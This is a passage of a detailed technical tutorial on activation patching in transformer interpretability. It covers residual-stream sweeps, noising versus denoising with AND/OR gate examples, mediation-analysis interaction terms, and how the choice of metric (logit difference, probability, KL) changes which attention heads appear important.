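The first ten columns and the bottom row extend the two bug checks described earlier. Patches before the first changed token do nothing, and after the final layer only patches at the last position have an effect. In the top row, the stream contains only embeddings, and the prompts differ in just one. Copying that embedding turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, which gives an effect of exactly 1, and copying any other embedding changes nothing. These rules fix 140 of the 195 cells in the full map, so you can learn something only from the other 55.

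Those 55 cells show the signal moving from the second name to the last token in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. A researcher who didn't know the circuit would learn which layers and position to examine for the heads responsible.

The map shows information moving between positions, but it shows little about what the model does with the information at one position. The duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", but restoring the stream there has a large effect both before and after they act, because later layers can redo the work from a clean input. The name movers act at the last token after the signal has arrived, and the high values in that column don't reveal them either. A model that copied "John" to the last token and only then checked whether it was a duplicate could also produce the same map.

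*how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* (2023), a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, offers a useful rule for maps drawn this way: information can move only to the right and down. The tutorial's example is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which GPT-2 small can continue with "Hart". The author copies activations from altered prompts into this one, and the three alterations give three different maps:

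- Changing "Hart" to "Carroll" shows the surname moving from its own position to the last token, mostly around layer 10.
- Changing the first "Alex" to "Sarah" shows a detour. In layer 4, information about the first name moves to the position of "Hart", and around layers 5 and 6 it moves on to the last token. The model seems to record next to the surname whose surname it is.
- Changing the last "Alex" to "Sarah" gives the full effect in the last column at every layer. This map is entirely fixed, because the only position that differs is also the one that produces the answer.

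The position a layer number refers to in these maps depends on where the researcher placed the hook. The notebook patches the stream before each layer and the tutorial patches it after each layer, so "layer 7" in the tutorial is the same place as "layer 8" in the notebook.

The patching effect also moves from the changed token to the last token in much larger recent models. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image and a question were safe together. In one example, the image shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the question changes from "Can I stand behind the railing?" to "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Patching the changed word restored nearly the whole gap in early layers and almost none of it later. On average, patching the last token did not restore more than half the gap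 until layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, counting from zero. These averages come from only 26 to 36 pairs per model.

Part of this agreement is guaranteed. When one token changes and the answer comes from another position, the effect at the changed token must fall from 1 to 0 across the layers, and the effect at the last token must rise from 0 to 1. The informative findings are the depth and sharpness of the transition and the much smaller average effects at the positions in between. In InternVL3-8B, the effect at the last token rose from 0.35 to 0.62 in a single layer. The small effects need careful interpretation because, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out, a weak effect at one position does not rule out information spread over several.

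If more than one position differs at the input, no single cell in the top row has to equal 1. The same study edited a region of the image and kept the question fixed. Patching the edited region in early layers generally restored less than the full gap. The image encoder can spread a local edit to other parts of the image before the language model's first layer, and many of the edited images also differed slightly from the originals outside the region.

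### Why the first MLP nearly always looks important

Sweeps of GPT-2's MLPs tend to show a large effect in layer 0 whatever the task. Zhang and Nanda attribute the large effects in the first layers of their factual-recall plots to the layer 0 MLP and leave it out of their analysis.

The usual explanation is that the first MLP extends the embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so one set of vectors has to serve two purposes. The first MLP can convert each token's vector into a form that suits the later layers, which then depend on its output for the token's identity. Patching the MLP's output at the changed token therefore has nearly the same effect as changing the token itself.

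A large effect from patching the first MLP, in layer 0, is real, but it mostly reflects the choice of prompts, so it is poor evidence that layer 0 performs the task. It can also dominate a plot's colour scale and make moderate effects in later layers hard to see, so it helps to plot the first MLP separately.

### Patching several adjacent layers together

When patching single layers has small effects, some researchers patch a sliding window of layers. They restore each layer together with its neighbours and plot the joint effect at the middle of the window. Meng and colleagues used such windows to find that restoring MLPs in GPT-2 XL had the largest effect in the early-middle layers.

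Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the peak comes from the window. They patched each MLP alone at the subject's last token and added up the effects of the layers in each window. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently, this sum would equal the joint effect. Using Meng and colleagues' noise corruption and probability as the measure, they found that the joint peak was larger:

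| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Across the other measures and corruptions tested, the joint peak was typically at least 20% larger. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than restoring them one at a time, for two possible reasons. When a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output. Restoring both layers replaces that output with the clean one. Several layers together may also make a large change to the answer that none of them can make alone.

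Under either explanation, the joint effect is real but belongs to the whole window, so plotting it at the middle layer makes the computation look more concentrated than it is. A window also spreads a strong single-layer effect over neighbouring layers. With a window of five, the first three points of the curve all include the MLP in layer 0, and all three are large in Zhang and Nanda's plots. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A paper that uses windows should show the single-layer curve beside the windowed one.

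### Models whose heads share keys and values

In GPT-2, every head computes its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Overwriting a shared key or value therefore changes every head in the group. Sharing reduces how many keys and values the model has to store and retrieve while it generates text, as machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains.

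Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, lists the numbers for three models:

| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Heads changed by one key or value patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 32 | 8 | 4 |

To change one head, Wessel patches $z$, the head's weighted sum of values before the output matrix $W_O$. Since $W_O$ is fixed, replacing $z$ has the same effect as replacing the head's output. Each query head has its own $z$, queries and attention pattern.

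Head numbering is easy to get wrong. According to TransformerLens' documentation, the library keeps keys and values in their shared form during a run and repeats them for each query head only when it computes the attention pattern and $z$. The copies are consecutive, so in Llama 3.1-8B key-value slot 0 serves query heads 0 to 3, and slot 3 serves query heads 12 to 15.

```
# Llama 3.1-8B, one layer; arrays are [batch, position, head, dimension]
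z[:, dst, 3, :] = clean_z[:, dst, 3, :]   # changes head 3
v[:, src, 3, :] = clean_v[:, src, 3, :]   # changes heads 12, 13, 14 and 15
```

The second line runs without an error, even if the researcher meant to patch head 3. `dst` is the position where the head writes, and `src` is a position from which it reads. Adding to the confusion, the library returns separate key and value weight matrices for every query head when a user asks for them, even though the activations remain shared.

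TransformerLens has a setting, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, that gives keys one slot per query head. To test one head's values alone without changing any settings, you can compute $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$ using that head's attention pattern from the corrupted run and the values from the clean run, then write the result into that head's $z$.

Patching $z$ lets you intervene on particular heads at a particular position. Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B the start of a three-token pattern whose third token should repeat the first. With no examples in the prompt, the model followed this rule 1% of the time. Copying $z$ at the final position for 16 circuit heads, out of the model's 208 heads, from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%. When 16 heads outside the circuit were patched instead, the rate was 0.5%.

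### Working from coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces such as the residual stream and then moving to smaller ones. In practice, the work can go in this order:

1. Sweep the residual stream by layer and position, using a pair that differs in one token. Check the fixed cells first, since an error there means a bug. Then note the layers in which the signal changes position.
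2. Sweep the attention and MLP outputs. Attention must account for any move between positions, while a large MLP effect points to processing at one position.
3. Sweep all the heads, including those in layers that looked unimportant, since effects within a layer can cancel. Then split the strongest heads by position. Under the role swap, only the last five of the 15 positions can have any effect, so even a full sweep by head and position needs 720 runs instead of 2,160.
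4. For the heads that remain, patch the queries, keys, values and pattern separately, and look at where the heads attend.
5. Patch neurons or sparse-autoencoder features only at the layers and positions that the earlier steps picked out.

The Alignment Forum tutorial follows much of this sequence in a two-layer model, again with the "Alex Hart" prompt. The residual map showed information about the first name moving to the surname's position in layer 0, and information about both names reaching the last token in layer 1. Patching each head in turn had a strong effect for head 1.6 and weaker effects for 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1. Splitting these effects by position and comparing the altered prompts suggested that 0.2 writes the first name at the surname's position, 0.1 detects the repeated "Alex", and 1.6 copies the surname to the end. The attention patterns fitted all three roles, but the role of head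 1.1 remained unclear.

The sweeps identify heads but don't show which heads pass information to which others. The tutorial's claim that head 1.6 uses the output of head 0.2 is an inference from the positions and the order of the layers. Testing that connection directly requires path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another.

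## Restoring a behaviour versus breaking it

A researcher also has to choose which run to copy from. The sweeps in the last section mostly restored clean activations in a corrupted run. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run instead can produce a very different ranking of the same components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, name mover 9.6 ranks second among the 144 heads when heads are restored one at a time, but 142nd when they are corrupted one at a time.

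### What each direction tests

Denoising, which copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other.

Both results depend on the run that receives the patch. A head whose clean output restores "Mary" is sufficient only together with everything the two prompts share, such as the model's ability to read an English sentence. A head whose replacement breaks the behaviour is necessary only in the sense that nothing else in the clean run compensated.

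Noising a head gives the same patched run as restoring everything except that head. Either way, the head's output is corrupted, the signals that pass around it are clean, and the later layers compute from this mixture. The noising effect is therefore the gap between the clean and corrupted runs minus the part that the rest of the model can restore without the head. A noising effect near zero shows that the rest of the model is enough without the head, but the head may still do useful work.

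According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), studies commonly show that patching a set of components changes the output, then present the set as *the* mechanism. This implies that the model needs these components and that no others could produce the same effect, but a sufficient set may be one of several. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards supporting the stronger claim. It also points out that necessity depends on whether the output on a specific input would have been different without the component. An average effect over many prompts doesn't establish this for any one of them.

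### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with three components, A, B and C. In their example, A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. Each component is 1 at its clean value and 0 at its corrupted value, and C is 1 only if A and B are both 1.

**C = A AND B**

| Patched | A, B, C after denoising | Effect | A, B, C after noising | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
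| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | | 1, 1, 1 | |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

A sweep that denoises single components finds only C, because restoring A leaves B corrupted. A noising sweep finds all three. If one input is enough to make C equal 1, the results reverse:

**C = A OR B**

| Patched | A, B, C after denoising | Effect | A, B, C after noising | Effect |
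|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | | 1, 1, 1 | |
| A | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Here the noising sweep finds only C, because corrupting A leaves B to do the job.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of gate, the adder, which sums its inputs' contributions. It proves that noising and denoising both recover every input of an adder, but only noising does so for an AND gate and only denoising does so for an OR gate.

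Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates in a transformer where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where components work in parallel, as backup heads do. But a chain of two heads behaves like an AND gate only if the later head also needs something else that the corruption changed. If the later head merely copied the earlier one, patching in either direction would find both heads.

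Whether a gate counts as AND or OR depends on which prompt the researcher labels as clean. Swapping the labels turns every 1 into a 0 and every AND into an OR. In the IOI role swap, where "Mary" is right for one prompt and "John" for the other, either prompt could be the clean one. Patching a head's activation from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt restores the head if the "Mary" prompt is clean, but the same patched run corrupts the head if the "John" prompt is clean. So "these heads form an AND gate" describes a labelled pair of prompts as well as the model.

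### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a toy model that uses only two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0.0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron 42 in layer 1 activates on the combination of the two words at that position and raises the logit of "Prize".

Their corrupted prompt is two random words. They also suggest narrower corruptions that replace only one of the words. The table shows the effect of patching each place, derived from the description of the circuit.

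| Patched place | Both words replaced, noising | Both words replaced, denoising | Only "Nobel" replaced, either direction | Only "Peace" replaced, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of head 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding of "Peace" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of neuron 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both words change, the neuron acts as an AND gate. Noising finds all four places and denoising finds only the neuron.

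The neuron can restore the answer alone because it read the output of head 0.0 and the embedding of "Peace" in the clean run, so its stored output contains the result of combining them. Pasting that output into the corrupted run produces "Prize" even though neither "Nobel" nor "Peace" appears in the prompt. As with the S-inhibition heads earlier, restoring a late component also restores everything it has read, so a denoising sweep tends to favour components near the output.

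Restoring both the output of head 0.0 and the embedding of "Peace" would also bring back "Prize", because together they contain all of the neuron's input. Denoising needs to restore only one complete cross-section of a circuit to succeed, whereas a test that noises everything outside the circuit has to leave the whole circuit clean.

The columns with one word replaced show why denoising and noising give more similar results on narrow prompt pairs. If "Peace" stays in place, the AND gate always has one of its inputs, so the path from "Nobel" through head 0.0 to the neuron behaves like a simple chain. Denoising then finds three places instead of one, and noising finds three instead of four. Comparing the two narrow corruptions also shows that head 0.0 handles "Nobel" and not "Peace", which neither denoising nor noising reveals when both words change.

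### Measuring the disagreement

Real components rarely behave as perfect gates, so it is useful to have a number for how far the two directions differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take one from causal mediation analysis. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ the patched component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output measure when the model runs on the clean input but $M$ has its corrupted value. Denoising then measures the pure indirect effect,

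$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

and noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect,

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction is the extra effect the component has when the rest of the model is in its clean state. A researcher who has patched in both directions already has all four numbers needed to calculate it.

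Researchers use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for two different quantities. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl used it for the quantity that denoising measures. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses NIE for the one that noising measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. An NIE reported without a formula could be either quantity, so readers should check which input the patched run used.

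Applied to component A in the gates above, with the average of the two inputs as an example of an adder, the definitions give:

| C | Clean run | Corrupted run | A denoised | A noised | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A positive interaction means the component has more effect when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative one means it has less.

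Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in which the corrupted prompt replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. The effects are changes in logit difference, and the heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Kind | PIE (denoising) | Rank | NIE (noising) | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
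| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

The denoising results match Zhang and Nanda's sweep with random names. Because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", restoring a name mover helps, but restoring a head that only helps to direct attention, such as 8.6 or 5.5, has almost no effect. Noising reverses the pattern. Other heads also supply "Mary" in the clean run, so corrupting the name mover 9.9 lowers the logit difference only slightly, while corrupting 8.6 or 5.5 lowers it by more than one point. In effect, the attention signal and the presence of the name form an AND gate.

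The two sweeps give different circuits if we keep the 26 highest-ranked heads from each, as many as the published circuit has. The noising sweep's top 26 include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but head 5.5 is the only one of those nine in the denoising sweep's top 26.

### What limits the interaction

The interaction has an upper bound. Let $\delta_M = M(a) - M(a')$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs. Let $\delta_B$ be the change in everything that goes around the component, which for an attention head means the incoming residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Finally, let $\Psi$ be the function by which the later layers turn the residual stream into the measured output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

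$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how curved $\Psi$ is. The maximum runs over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams of the four runs.

A one-dimensional example shows how curvature affects the interaction. Suppose the residual stream is 0 in the corrupted run, and that in the clean run the component adds 1 and everything else adds 2. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the output is 0 in the corrupted run, 1 after denoising, 4 after noising and 9 in the clean run. The PIE is 1, the NIE is 5 and the interaction is 4. The bound is also 4, the product of the two distances (1 and 2) and the second derivative of $z^2$ (2). If $\Psi(z) = 3z$ instead, the outputs are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so both directions give an effect of 3 and the interaction is zero.

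The interaction is therefore zero if the component's output doesn't change between the inputs, if nothing around it changes, or if the later layers just add the two changes. Similar prompts keep both distances small. For six IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Very different prompts can produce a large interaction but don't have to, because the bound is only an upper limit.

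To see how much this matters, they ranked all the heads by average PIE and again by average NIE, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
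| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (years), last two digits changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than (years), last two digits changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, as the bound would suggest. Symmetry may also contribute. Suppose a dataset contains every pair twice, with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped the second time, and the measure is the logit difference. Denoising a pair then produces the same patched run as noising the reversed pair, and the two effects are equal. Averaged over the dataset, PIE and NIE must be equal even if the interaction is large in every pair, because positive and negative interactions cancel. The eight IOI prompts in the TransformerLens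 notebook form such a set. The subject-verb and swapped-name tasks exchange two valid prompts and may come close to this, but the other corruptions go only one way. It is safer to calculate the interaction for each pair and look at its spread before averaging.

The low correlations also need careful interpretation because they give every head the same weight, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order means little. A correlation of 0.15 in GPT-2 medium doesn't by itself show that the two directions give different results for the strongest heads, although in GPT-2 small they clearly do.

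Tests on artificial models can miss this problem. Tracr is a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, and researchers use these models to check circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component or input pair. A method that only restores a behaviour, or only breaks it, could perform well on most of these programs and still miss heads in a trained model.

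### Patching between two versions of a model

The donor and the recipient can also be two versions of one model that read the same prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this design to study what fine-tuning changes inside OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock scored them with $d'$, which measures how well a model's preference for one answer separates the two kinds of text. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the preference for an answer tends to be stronger on texts where that answer is wrong.

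Both models became worse at summarising textbook chapters when their developers fine-tuned them on example dialogues. Copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model therefore tests what restores the earlier score, and copying in the opposite direction tests what lowers it. The table shows the results of swapping the residual stream after layer 16 of 32, at the positions that follow the text.

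| Run | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's activations | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base model with the fine-tuned model's activations | −0.42 | −0.61 |

In both models and both directions, the activations after the text carried the difference. Exchanging the activations of the text itself at the same layer changed almost nothing. Because the two directions agree, the result is stronger than one from a sweep in a single direction. However, some of the mixed models gave values outside the range of their two sources. The base version of Apertus fell to −0.42, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so the patch did more than transfer one model's judgement to the other.

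As with the "Prize" neuron, information from the text had already reached the positions after it in earlier layers. Laubrock repeated the patches at 12 depths and found that the text's own activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12 in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. The result at layer 16 shows where the difference is by that depth, which may not be where it arises.

On a different task, restoring the behaviour and breaking it gave different results. Several base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the later training fixed this. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the trained model's activations for the statement into the base model closed at most 19% of the gap between the two models. Copying the base model's activations into the trained model removed nearly all of the improvement, lowering $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11 and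 to 0.20 at layer 14.

If this result reflects an AND gate, the trained model needs both its own encoding of the statement and its own later processing. Alternatively, the base model's activations may fit badly into the trained model and disrupt it, whatever they contain about the statement. Laubrock also advises caution because the Gemma base model put only 19% of its probability on the two permitted answers, below the study's usual cutoff of 30%.

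Noising can also miss an effect, as it could with the fine-tuned Apertus. The model's $d'$ on the negated statements was already the highest the test could record. A patch could weaken the model's preference without changing the order of the statements, and $d'$ would stay the same.

### Patching between correct and hallucinated answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used the same model and prompt for both runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with the incorrect "Yangon", and only random sampling caused the difference. Akarlar sampled 61 prompts 20 times each and found 27 that gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers.

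For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied the residual stream at one layer, just after the first sampled token, from one run into a run with the opposite outcome. The model then continued generating text. Each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials.

| Copy | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated into correct (answer becomes wrong) | 87.5%, layer 20 | 68.5% |
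| Correct into hallucinated (answer becomes right) | 33.3%, layer 24 | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty. The gap between the averages is too large to be chance, but there is a simpler possible explanation in the model's ordinary error rate. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without any patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If most continuations fail anyway, almost any disturbance of a correct run could make it fail. Testing this would require copying an irrelevant vector into correct runs and counting the errors. Akarlar ran this kind of control only in the opposite direction, where vectors from unrelated prompts corrected 12.5% of the hallucinated runs.

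The peak values are also unreliable. Each is the highest value across 28 layers, with no correction for the number of layers tried, as Akarlar acknowledges. The 95% interval for the 33.3% figure runs from about 18% to 53%. The paper reports different rates for what should be the same patch at layer 20. The share of corrected answers is 20.8% in the sweep over layers, 29.2% in the sweep over generation steps, 12.5% in a test of longer patches, and 33.3% in the comparison with the controls. The share of corrupted answers is 87.5% in the sweep over layers but 58.3% in the test of longer patches.

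### Choosing a direction

An experiment meant to show that a behaviour depends on a component should corrupt that component in the clean run (noising), while one meant to show that an activation is enough to switch the answer should restore it in the corrupted run (denoising). Nadaf's reward-model library makes the same distinction, using noising by default to find components that must stay intact and denoising to find those that can flip the model's preference on their own.

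In an exploratory search, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the components form AND gates or OR gates, so either direction alone may miss some of them. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), for example, the two directions agreed for block 1 but not for the later blocks. Noising any one of those later blocks removed at most 3.6% of the gap, which on its own would suggest that they hardly matter. For the heads of GPT-2 small, sweeping in both directions doubles the number of patched runs per prompt pair from 144 to 288. If that takes too much compute, it still makes sense to run both directions on the strongest candidates and on any component that the proposed explanation needs but the sweep missed.

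| Denoising effect | Noising effect | Likely reading | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component carries the difference, and little else can replace it | Patch smaller parts of it |
| Small | Large | It works only together with something else that the corruption changed | Use a narrower prompt pair, or restore it with a suspected partner |
| Large | Small | It is enough alone, but the model can manage without it | Corrupt it together with suspected substitutes |
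| Small | Small | It has no visible role on this pair when patched alone | Patch it together with related components |

A disagreement is evidence of a gate only if neither unpatched run is at the limit of the measure and an irrelevant vector doesn't have the same effect as the real one. An average interaction near zero is a reason to check the individual pairs too.

A component can matter even if patching it has little effect in either direction. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1. Restoring A in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still 0, and corrupting A in the clean run does nothing because C and D are still 1. The PIE, NIE and interaction of A are all zero, yet restoring A and B together restores the behaviour.

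## Choosing the measure of the effect

A run of GPT-2 small ends in 50,257 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. To measure an effect, a researcher has to reduce these logits to one number, and the choice of number can change which components look important. In Zhang and Nanda's role-swap sweep, negative name mover 11.10 stood out when they scored the runs by logit difference, but not when they scored them by probability.

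### The common measures

Let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ its probability. In the IOI task, the right answer $r$ is "Mary" and the wrong answer $w$ is "John".

| Measure | Formula | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w$ | How strongly the model prefers one answer to the other |
| Log probability | $\log p_r = z_r - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$ | How well the right answer does against the whole vocabulary |
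| Probability | $p_r$ | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Accuracy or rank | 1 if $r$ is the top token, otherwise 0; or the place of $r$ in the ranking | Whether the answer changes |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v p_v^{\text{clean}} \log (p_v^{\text{clean}} / p_v)$ | How far the whole output is from the clean output |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat.

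Any of these measures can serve as $m$ in the normalised effect. The formula given earlier is for denoising. For noising, the numerator is the fall from the clean run:

$$E_{\text{noise}} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}$$

Values below 0 or above 1 are possible in both directions, and a later section covers how to read them.

### Why logit difference suits a transformer

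The final residual stream is a sum of what the embedding and every component wrote. If $c_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the scale by which the final layer norm divides the stream, then, apart from constant terms,

$$z_r - z_w = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_k (u_r - u_w) \cdot c_k$$

Each component adds its own term, and as long as $\sigma$ hardly changes, the size of that term doesn't depend on what the other components wrote. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On the IOI prompt it adds 1 to the logit difference, whether "Mary" was already almost certain or less likely than "John". Its effect on the probability of "Mary" would depend on that starting point. The argument covers only direct contributions to the output. A patch can also change what later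 components compute, and those changes need not be additive.

Subtracting one logit from the other also removes anything that raises both equally. Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by the same amount. It helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so the logit difference doesn't change. The logit, probability and log probability of "Mary" all rise. The logit on its own also has an arbitrary zero, since adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output.

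The difference between two log probabilities equals the logit difference, because the term $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$ cancels.

### How probability distorts an effect

Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, and the logit difference is $d$. The probability of "Mary" is then $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The table shows the effect of a patch that adds 2 to $d$ from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Change in log probability | Change in probability | Top answer |
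|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 1.98 | 1.6 points | Stays "John" |
| −1 to +1 | 1.00 | 46 points | Changes to "Mary" |
| +4 to +6 | 0.02 | 1.6 points | Stays "Mary" |

Measured by probability, the same contribution looks nearly 30 times as large in the middle of the range as at the low end. Log probability doesn't understate contributions at the low end, but it saturates at the top. In general, if the right answer has probability $p$, a small increase $\delta$ in its logit raises its log probability by about $(1-p)\,\delta$ and its probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$.

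In a sweep over layers, some measures can make gradual changes look sudden. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for one experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly, but the probability jumped. Log probability levelled off after that layer, although the logit difference could still grow. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit overtook those of the last competitors, and did not reflect the other changes.

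Accuracy and rank have this problem most severely. If five heads each add 1 to a logit difference of −4.5, restoring any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so all five score zero. If four are already active, restoring the fifth makes the answer correct, so it appears to account for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploratory sweeps. Accuracy is better suited to a confirmatory test, which checks whether the proposed circuit still gets the answer right.

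Probability can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, in windows of five layers. They then divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by those at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

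With noise, the two measures rank the positions differently. Meng and colleagues used probability and noise when they concluded that the last subject token is decisive. One likely reason for the difference is that a low starting probability exaggerates large effects relative to small ones, as the first two rows of the earlier table show. The last token may still have a special role, but the effects are much less concentrated there when measured by logit difference.

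### The floor that hides harmful heads

A probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching a head could therefore lower that average by at most 0.03, however strongly the head suppressed the answer.

The effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. With a threshold of two standard deviations from the mean, a harmful head had to score below −0.027, which required reducing the answer's probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected. Logit difference has no lower bound, so it does not limit the size of harmful effects in this way.

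The corruption determines how much further the answer's probability can fall, and so whether probability can reveal negative heads. Adding noise left the answer with an average probability of 0.13, which was high enough for measuring probability to reveal both negative heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones left it at 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither, while logit difference could still detect them. This is Zhang and Nanda's main reason for advising against probability.

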